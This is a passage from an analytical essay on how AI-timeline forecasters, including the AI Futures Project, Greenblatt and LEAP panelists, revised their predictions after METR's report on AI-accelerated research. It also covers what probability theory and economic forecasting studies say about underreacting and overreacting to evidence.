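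Kokotajlo made one more change. He had thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, and Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut this to one year. The definition of an automated coder stayed the same, but he now thought that a lower benchmark score would be enough. On a steady trend with four-month doublings, that saves

$$4 \times \log_2 3 \approx 6.3 \text{ months}$$

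This is a little over a third of his shift of about a year and a half. Lowering the requirement would shorten the forecast less in the project's model, in which doublings tend to speed up. Lifland moved about as far without lowering it, so the new data and the faster trend could have produced a shift of that size by themselves. Still, Opus 4.6 raised the latest data point, steepened the trend and lowered the requirement in Kokotajlo's forecast. If METR's tasks happened to suit that model, all three changes would have been too large.

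Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote in August that their timelines hadn't changed much, although Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved more than half a year earlier. They had a new way of forecasting it, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If the speed-up is now $U$, the speed-up required is $U^*$, and the part above 1 doubles every $D$ months, then

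$$\text{wait} = D \times \log_2\frac{U^* - 1}{U - 1}$$

The calculation subtracts 1 from each speed-up because a speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20, and that the speed-up minus 1 doubled every five months. These estimates put the automated coder about 21 months away, in May 2028. The full model, which also allows the trend to accelerate, gave earlier dates. Methods based on time horizons and on revenue gave similar answers, and Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason to be a bit more confident.

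The August forecasts also assume, for the first time, that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing them down. The AI Futures Project's earlier documentation had implied that its forecasts allowed for such delays, but the project admits that the authors hadn't thought much about this and that some had assumed the opposite. Anyone who had been allowing for delays would now give an earlier date even if their view of the technology hadn't changed.

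### A result with less than a 4% chance

Three months later, the same forecasters made a much larger revision. Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how the team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

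Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI by itself was therefore making progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is roughly what we get if the causes multiply and AI accounts for 80% of a doubling:

$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$$

The project's model runs many simulated futures, each with slightly different settings. Even with Kokotajlo's August settings, which were the most aggressive, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

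A forecaster who sees such an unlikely result can blame luck or the model. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a model is sound, and thinks the result had a 4% chance if it is and a 40% chance if it isn't. Afterward, their confidence in the model should be

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.04}{0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.4} \approx 29\%$$

Lifland and colleagues did conclude that their model had been wrong. They looked for the cause, but described that analysis as highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. So they kept the model and filtered it, discarding every simulated future in which the speed-up hadn't reached the level METR's estimate implied. They also tried several simpler methods:

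| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filter the simulations by the speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in AI's *research taste*, its skill at choosing directions and experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much the speed-up grows with each step in AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
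| Extend the trend in how much employees say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The filtered date comes from the few simulations that matched reality, which are unusual in other ways too. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the date later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of those simulations. Most of the methods depend on evidence from inside one company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks.

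All the authors came to think that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They named METR's report as the biggest single reason, so new data was the main cause this time. The revision was larger than it looks because the milestone has changed since August. An AI that automates all of AI research must also automate the programming, so anyone who expects the researcher in 2027 should expect the automated coder by then too. Lifland's August forecast for the coder was January 2030, so his forecast moved at least two years earlier in less than three months.

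METR's finding said as much about the present as about the future. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the overall pace means speeding up researchers by far more. AI improves through greater computing power and better software. If software normally provides a share $s$ of progress and the growth of computing power doesn't change, software research must speed up by a factor $m$ to double the total:

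$$(1 - s) + s\,m = 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

With $s$ between a half and two thirds, the required speed-up in software research, $m$, is between 2.5 and 3, which matches Cotra's estimate. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and if labor and experiments matter equally, software research speeds up only by the square root of the speed-up in labor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts $m$ between 2 and 3, so AI would have to make researchers 4 to 9 times as productive. Discoveries also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more help. Cotra's rough guess for the current figure is ten. In August, Kokotajlo had thought that AI made programmers only twice as fast.

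This reasoning depends on the accuracy of METR's estimate. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. If AI caused 80% of an acceleration of 1.4, its contribution would be only about 1.3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders who revised their forecasts therefore had to rely largely on METR's judgment.

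### Revisions by Greenblatt, Sentinel and Samotsvety

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, made a smaller revision in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5. He lowered his probability that AI could automate all AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. His probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%.

The same evidence had pulled him in two directions. AI had improved less during 2025 than in the fastest cases he had considered, which made very early dates less likely. But it had kept improving quickly, which made him more confident that the trend would last. Greenblatt also explains why a slightly slower year mattered so much for the early date, which depended on several steps in a row:

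- AI would have to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. He gave this a 25% chance, because time horizons would have to double every 96 days and he expected about 170.
- Going from there to automating all research engineering would probably take well over another year.
- Automating the rest of AI research might then take between three months and a year and a half.

A reader asked Greenblatt whether he was reading too much into one product, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap rather than impressive. He replied on the Redwood Research blog that most of his revision didn't come from GPT-5, and that its release had only prompted him to write up what he had learned that year.

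In 2026, he moved the other way. He had expected time horizons on programming tasks with easily checked results to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised that estimate to around 20 times, called the earlier one a mistake and predicted faster progress for the rest of the year. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, also from Redwood Research, he wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four times as fast. He thought this very unlikely.

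Forecasting groups have made large revisions too. In September 2022, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong tournament records, gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years. The team met again in January 2023 and moved its forecast earlier. In November 2026, Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

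### Can forecasters know what changed their minds?

Forecasters may not know or remember why they changed their minds. Lifland moved his date for AGI from 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024, and he writes that he forgets exactly why. He thinks he moved it to 2035 later that year at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. He is surer why he moved it from 2060 to 2050 in July 2022, because he wrote at the time that he had badly underestimated AI's progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU.

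When Kokotajlo moved his date from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he credited an argument by Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic. He added that it probably convinced him only because other events had already shaped his intuitions, such as diminishing gains from *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Without that addition, readers would have attributed the change to the argument alone.

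Old forecasts can be as hard to reconstruct as old reasons. In the project's records, Kokotajlo's date for AGI moved from 2050 to 2030 during 2020, his largest revision in a single year. But the first date is a guess based on the 40% chance he gave to high-level machine intelligence by 2040. The second comes from a remark about the "point of no return", after which people could no longer change how things turn out. That point might come well before AGI, so part of the 20-year move may reflect a change of definition.

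Forecasters' reasons for a revision are more credible when they write them down before the evidence arrives. Kokotajlo did this in December 2025, and his April revision followed the rule he had set. This is only a loose check on his reasons, because he hadn't specified how far he would move. He had also mentioned private information that pointed to earlier dates, and readers can't tell how much it contributed to the revision.

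Forecasting models protect less against hindsight than their precision suggests, because people choose the settings. When three methods agreed in August 2026, the authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously picked numbers that supported their existing views. They had tried to choose the settings before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the simple speed-up model's results when he chose his settings for it.

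### Many forecasters, few sources

These forecasters also influence one another. In August 2025, Kokotajlo moved his date for AGI to the end of 2029 just after discussing the subject with Greenblatt. A year later, surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested that the speed-up from AI was doubling about every 3.6 months, but Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. With 3.6 months, the simple formula gives November 2027 instead of May 2028. Greenblatt helped Cotra with the modeling for her November article, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on it.

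So when several of them revise in the same month, they provide less evidence than the same number of strangers would. If the errors of $n$ forecasters all have a correlation of $r$ with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent forecasters. With four people and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation for this group, but in November they were nearly all reacting to one report.

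Their audience may also influence their forecasts. The AI Futures Project wants companies to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI, and a forecast of 2027 makes that case more urgent. It released its November forecasts quickly for that reason, with a warning that the modeling might contain errors. But its members spent most of 2025 moving their dates later, which weakened their case and brought them embarrassing headlines. Those revisions are some evidence that they don't choose dates for effect.

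### Critics on both sides

Some critics thought that the project treated AI progress as faster than it was. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and later raised this to 75%. An essay on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction. Lifland and Kokotajlo's own estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research, the measure closest to real-world usefulness, was only 17% of what they had predicted.

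One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue, another sign of real-world usefulness, had since risen above the scenario's prediction. The project later added that AI's speed-up of progress had fallen so far behind the scenario partly because the scenario had started from too high an estimate. By November, the AI Futures authors calculated from METR's figures that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. If METR is right, the measure that had been least favorable to them is now among the most favorable.

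Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November revisions but thinks many of them only make up for a failure to update earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months, and he asks why forecasters needed METR to confirm it. He also worries that some people are now overreacting. His own probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat below 50%.

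The August update considered some of this earlier evidence but discounted it. In April, Anthropic's employees had estimated the speed-up from AI at a factor of four on average. Kokotajlo used a factor of two, because employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, an earlier METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, and Greenblatt's private estimate for AI research work as a whole was 1.7. The idea that Anthropic was accelerating was therefore not new when METR's November report came out, but forecasters trusted METR more than the company's own staff.

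## How much should a forecast move, and do forecasters move too little or too much?

Mowshowitz complains that forecasters waited for METR before revising, which would be *underreaction*, or moving too little when evidence arrives. He also worries that some people then moved too far, which would be *overreaction*. Judging either claim requires knowing how far a forecast should move. Probability theory partly answers this, even when nobody knows what the right forecast would have been. Long-running panels in economics and geopolitics show how real forecasters compare with that standard.

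### Forecasters shouldn't be able to predict their own revisions

The 2023 project on AI risk relied on the rule that a person's possible future forecasts must average out to the present one. To see why, take an imaginary forecaster, Priya, who gives a 30% chance that AI will transform society by the end of 2040. If she expects next year's news to raise her forecast to 35% on average, she already has grounds for saying 35% today. If $p_t$ is her present forecast, then

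$$\mathrm{E}[p_{t+1} \mid \text{what she knows now}] = p_t$$

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*. Priya can still expect her forecast to change, and she can think one direction is more likely. For example, she might see a 90% chance that it will rise to 32% and a 10% chance that it will fall to 12%, which average out to 30%.

The rule applies only to a fixed event, such as transformation by the end of 2040, not to a moving deadline such as "within 15 years".

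### How much movement to expect

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, used this rule to work out how much a rational forecast should move. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. They measure uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain.

Start with a single revision, from $p_0$ to $p_1$. The expected movement is

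$$\mathrm{E}\big[(p_1-p_0)^2\big] = \mathrm{E}[p_1^2] - 2p_0\,\mathrm{E}[p_1] + p_0^2 = \mathrm{E}[p_1^2] - p_0^2$$

The last step uses the martingale rule, $\mathrm{E}[p_1] = p_0$. The same rule gives the expected fall in uncertainty:

$$p_0(1-p_0) - \mathrm{E}\big[p_1(1-p_1)\big] = \mathrm{E}[p_1^2] - p_0^2$$

So the two are equal. This is true of every later revision as well, and adding them all up gives

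$$\mathrm{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = p_0(1-p_0) - \mathrm{E}\big[p_T(1-p_T)\big]$$

When the question resolves, no uncertainty remains, so the last term is zero. The expected total movement of Priya's 30% forecast should therefore be $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$.

This is easy to check if Priya learns nothing until the end. Her forecast then has a 70% chance of dropping to zero, a squared change of 0.09, and a 30% chance of jumping to 100%, a squared change of 0.49. The average squared change is 0.21. If news arrives gradually, the sum of her squared changes will differ from one possible future to another, but its average will still be 0.21.

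Here are two paths that her forecast could take if AI doesn't transform society by the deadline:

| Path | Forecasts in percent | Total movement |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 30, 25, 20, 15, 10, 5, 0 | 0.015 |
| Jumpy | 30, 60, 20, 50, 10, 40, 0 | 0.75 |

The jumpy path has more than three times the expected movement, but it doesn't prove that Priya is irrational. Since movement can't be negative and averages 0.21 for a rational forecaster, such a forecaster could have total movement of 0.75 or more up to 28% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin derive a tighter limit for extreme cases. For a forecast that starts at 30%, total movement above about 2.5 would reject rational updating with 95% confidence.

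On a single question, no total is low enough to do the same. Suppose an event has a 3.5% chance of happening in each of the next ten years, or about 30% overall. In the 70% of cases where it doesn't happen, a rational forecast falls gradually to zero, with a total movement of only 0.009. In the other 30%, the forecast jumps to 100% when the event happens, and the total averages about 0.68. The overall average is 0.21, as it should be, but most people who follow such a question will see a long run of small revisions in the same direction.

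### Why median dates drift later

The median dates that many AI forecasters publish don't follow the martingale rule.

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster thinks advanced AI has the same chance of arriving every year, about 3.4%, so the median date is 2046. By 2031, AI hasn't arrived and the forecaster has learned nothing else. The yearly chance is still 3.4% and the median is still 20 years away, so the date has moved to 2051, a delay the forecaster could have predicted in 2026.

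| Situation at the start of 2031 | Chance | Probability of arrival by 2046 | Median date | Mean date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has arrived | 16% | 100% | 2028 on average | 2028 on average |
| AI hasn't arrived | 84% | 41% | 2051 | 2060 |
| Weighted average | | 50% | 2047 | 2055 |
| Original forecast in 2026 | | 50% | 2046 | 2055 |

The probability and the mean date both average out to the original forecast, but the median date doesn't. Surveys cover only forecasters in the second row, because researchers stop asking when AI will arrive once it has arrived. A forecaster in that row has moved the median date five years later and cut the probability of arrival by 2046 from 50% to 41%, without any bad news about AI.

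The size of the drift depends on the forecast. Someone who thought transformative AI was equally likely to arrive at any time between 2026 and 2066 would also start with a median of 2046, but five years without its arrival would make that median only two and a half years later.

So a date that moves later doesn't show that a forecaster has become more skeptical, and a date that doesn't change suggests some encouraging news. The AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, but with a constant yearly chance, six years without news would have pushed it from 2061 to 2067. The passage of time could also explain part of the AI Futures Project's shift to later dates in 2025, but not its shift back to earlier ones in 2026. To test whether such forecasters update rationally, researchers need to track the probability of arrival by a fixed year.

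### Economists move too slowly as a group

Economists have tested these ideas for decades, because many of them forecast the same quantity several times before it is known. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) tested whether one revision helps to predict the next, which it shouldn't if forecasters make full use of what they know. But in 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, successive revisions were positively correlated, so an upward revision tended to follow another. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, by Nordhaus and Durlauf, examined about 1,200 revisions by four major forecasters and their consensus between 1978 and 1982. The forecasters were slow to incorporate news, as if they disliked large, rapid changes.

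A later test compares each revision with the error that remains after it:

$$\text{outcome} - \text{new forecast} = a + b \times \text{revision}$$

If $b$ is positive, outcomes tend to be higher than forecast after an upward revision, so the revision was too small; a negative $b$ means it was too large. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, applied this test to average forecasts and found widespread underreaction. For US inflation, $b$ was 1.2. When the average forecast rose by one percentage point, inflation typically ended up 1.2 points above the new forecast, so the forecast had risen only 45% as much as it should have. Across 13 economic variables, $b$ averaged about 0.7.

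An average can underreact even when its members don't. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the same test on individuals. They used 22 series of forecasts from two surveys of American professionals, each with about 40 participants at a time, looking roughly a year ahead. For the average forecast, $b$ was positive in 17 of the 22 series. For individuals, it was negative in 14. Here are some of the results:

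| Quantity | $b$ for the average forecast | $b$ for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| GDP before adjusting for inflation | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Consumer prices | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| Ten-year government bond rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Central bank's short-term interest rate | 0.61 | 0.20 |

The top two rows can both be true if forecasters notice different news. Suppose two independent pieces of news, $A$ and $B$, each raise or lower growth by one point. Half the forecasters see only $A$, the other half see only $B$, and everyone overreacts by 30%. Someone who sees $A$ revises by $1.3A$, which leaves an error of $B - 0.3A$. Since $B$ averages zero whatever $A$ is, this person's $b$ is $-0.3/1.3$, or about −0.23. But the average forecast moves by only $0.65(A+B)$, because only half the group saw each piece of news. The remaining error is $0.35(A+B)$, so the group's $b$ is about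 +0.54. Both values are close to the actual ones for GDP.

Real forecasters seem to follow different news. For every quantity in the study, it was common for fewer than 80% of them to revise in the same direction in a given quarter.

The evidence on individuals is less secure than the evidence on averages. Random errors make $b$ negative, because a forecast that is accidentally too high counts as both an upward revision and an overestimate. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by comparing revisions for one quarter with errors for another, and still found overreaction. But Jeff Fuhrer, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, concluded that people significantly underreact after studying individual answers from three surveys, including one that Bordalo and colleagues used. Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to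 REH*, found that individual forecasters' values of $b$ for inflation aren't stable over time, which casts doubt on describing them as simply overreacting or underreacting.

### The best geopolitical forecasters take small steps

The US intelligence tournament that Satopää and colleagues analyzed also recorded how people revised their forecasts. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 of its forecasters on 481 questions, half of which stayed open for 81 days or less. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points between them. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and moved by 11 points at a time.

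Forecasters who revised more often were more accurate, and so were those who made smaller revisions. The researchers measured accuracy with Brier scores, which here run from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible). A typical forecaster who moved by 10 points at a time would score 0.33, and one who moved by 31 points would score 0.39. Frequency made about the same difference. People who made small, frequent revisions averaged 0.29, compared with 0.43 for people who made large, infrequent ones.

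Forecasters who made small revisions were more accurate mostly because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction, so a forecaster wouldn't necessarily improve by making smaller revisions. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, scores got up to 4% worse. With revisions 20% to 30% larger, scores improved by 0.3%, so by this test forecasters underreacted slightly.

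The movement test instead suggests that forecasters move too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 forecasters from the same tournament and found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half. This result and the earlier one could both be right if forecasts moved back and forth too much early on but didn't go far enough toward 0% or 100% at the end, when the outcome was often nearly certain.

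Noise is another possible explanation, because random errors add movement without adding information. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that, for beliefs near 50%, errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points to explain the whole excess, which they considered implausible. But the difference between Dutch men's two answers about living to 75 had a standard deviation of 18 points, which works out to about 13 points of error in each answer. Tournament forecasters had probably thought harder about their numbers, so noise may explain only part of the excess.

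### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Whether people overreact may depend on how informative the news is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, point out that earlier experiments mostly used strong evidence and mostly found underreaction. In the simplest part of their own experiment, 500 people saw signals of 16 strengths, each favoring one of two possibilities that had been equally likely. A signal that is right 60% of the time, for example, should move a rational person from 50% to 60%.

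People went too far when signals were right less than about 64% of the time, and not far enough when signals were more reliable than that. They treated the very weakest signals as roughly twice as strong as they were. If $S$ is the signal's true strength, measured as the logarithm of the odds that it is right, the strength people perceived was about

$$\hat{S} = 0.88\,S^{0.76}$$

By this formula, a signal that should move someone to 52% moves them to about 53%, and one that should move them to 90% moves them only to about 83%. The first error is small, but a person who makes it with every minor piece of news will end up with a forecast that swings far too much.

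Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in markets, where the stakes are higher. They used more than five million sports bets and four million daily prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. News is usually weak evidence about an outcome that is months away and much stronger evidence about one that is days away. Prices moved too much when the outcome was distant. In the last two weeks or so before the outcome, options prices moved too little or about the right amount.

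AI forecasters mostly see weak evidence about a distant outcome. One more benchmark score adds little information about 2040, so forecasters who follow AI news closely may be in danger of overreacting. With rare, highly informative evidence, the danger is reacting too little. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, which the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance, may have been evidence of this kind.

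### Did LEAP's panelists move too much?

The movement rule also applies to a panelist's expected level on the Technological Richter Scale, with the variance of the forecast in place of $p(1-p)$. Between now and the end of 2040, the squared changes in that expected level should add up, on average, to the variance of the panelist's current forecast.

Experts' average probabilities have a variance of about 1.3. If half of this comes from disagreement between experts, as it does across LEAP's questions in general, the typical expert's own forecast has a variance of about 0.65. Panelists' changes over nine months had an estimated standard deviation of about 0.9 levels, or an average squared change of about 0.8. This seems to be more than the 0.65 that rational forecasters would expect over the whole period to 2040.

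If news arrived at a steady rate, forecasters would get only about 5% of the total in nine months. The standard deviation of their changes would then be about 0.18 levels, and hardly anyone would move by more than one level.

These figures are rough, and the nine months were eventful. A single shock can cause as much movement as would normally be expected over many years. But a shock that everyone interpreted the same way would have moved most panelists in the same direction, and the large revisions went both ways. The excess movement could come from noise in the answers, overreaction, or panelists being less certain about 2040 than their probabilities implied.

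The Forecasting Research Institute has each panelist's full set of probabilities from both waves, so it could replace this estimate with a real test. The test would compare the squared change in each panelist's forecast with the fall in that forecast's variance.

### A thousand people can be one observation

If AI experts behave like economists, the panel's average is still too low, even after its rise, and will keep rising. With a $b$ of 0.7, a rise of 0.2 levels would be followed by another 0.14. But economists' averages lag because different people notice different news, and AI forecasters all see the same major model releases. LEAP's panelists can also see the panel's average forecasts, which should help news spread through the group.

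If the average rises again in the next wave, that alone won't show that the experts underreacted the first time, because rational forecasters would also raise their forecasts after a second surprise. Suppose AI progress beats expectations in 2026 and, for unrelated reasons, beats them again in 2027. Every panelist might raise their forecast twice, and each revision would be justified. Their agreement would add almost no evidence of underreaction, because they would all be responding to the same two events.

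A large panel helps little when its forecasters influence one another. If the revisions of any two panelists have a correlation of just 0.1, the formula for such panels implies that 264 people provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and that no panel of any size could provide more than that. Augenblick and Rabin had 593,218 forecasts of only 291 events, so they widened their margins of error to account for the news shared by people forecasting the same event.

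A forecast can also rationally rise several times in a row without any surprises. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's examples, a politician will win an election unless he commits a gaffe, so his chances rise slightly each day he doesn't. Similarly, a forecaster might think that AI will transform society by 2040 unless progress stalls. Each year without a stall should raise the forecast a little, while a stall would lower it a lot.

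Forecasters may also have started with too low a probability of rapid progress. Their forecasts would then tend to rise repeatedly, even if they weighed each new piece of evidence correctly. This is hard to distinguish from Mowshowitz's charge that people failed to update earlier, since both lead to the same series of upward revisions.

### How many waves would a test need?

Three waves produce two changes in the average, so there is only one comparison to make between changes. If rises and falls are equally likely, six changes in a row will all go in the same direction about 3% of the time. Even if every change went the same way, it would therefore take seven waves to pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

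A realistic pattern would be less tidy. If successive changes in the average have some positive correlation, this is roughly how many waves a panel would need for an 80% chance of detecting it:

| Correlation between successive changes | Waves needed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 31 |
| 0.3 | 87 |

LEAP will fall far short because it will repeat its questions only once a year for three years. Asking every month would produce 31 waves in two and a half years, but less would happen between waves, and noise would be a bigger problem in studying individuals. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies these tests to AI agents, notes that successive changes share one random error with opposite signs. If a panelist's second answer is too high by accident, the first change is too large and the next one too small. If answers varied only through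 noise, the correlation between successive changes would be −0.5, so noise can hide the positive correlation that underreaction produces.

Another way to get more data is to combine questions. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) showed that pooling forecasts of different events makes such tests more powerful when there are only a few forecasts of each. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their movement test only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take about 15 questions that start at 30% and run until the outcome is known. Even then, the test would often miss underreaction. In their simulations of people who gave evidence 85% of the weight it deserved, the test detected the underreaction 25% of the time with 30 sequences of forecasts and 63% of the time with 100.

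LEAP's short-range questions could eventually provide that many, if the team asks them again before they resolve. The questions would have to cover separate subjects, such as drug approvals, electricity use and mathematics, because one new model could move forecasts for a dozen benchmarks at once.

### From 81 days to 15 years

Even a clear result on short-range questions might not apply to forecasts about 2040. The tournament's forecasters could learn from practice, because their questions resolved within months and they saw their scores. Nobody has had that practice with forecasts of transformative AI. The test that compares revisions with later errors can't be used on the 2040 question until it resolves.

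The tournament's questions also favored small revisions in a way that questions about AI may not. About 92% of them depended on timing, such as whether a president would leave office by a certain date, and most ended with no change. On questions like these, the right response to a quiet month is usually to lower the forecast slightly. Atanasov and colleagues found that on the roughly one in four questions that didn't fit this pattern, the link between small revisions and accuracy was only about a third as strong and could have been due to chance.

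They also warn that their findings may not hold where large shifts are common, as in drug trials, where months without news end in one decisive result. If AI's effects build up gradually, a forecaster who moves by a few points at a time will probably do well. But if a few breakthroughs or political decisions determine the outcome, the best forecasters may have to make large revisions that would have suggested poor judgment in the tournament.
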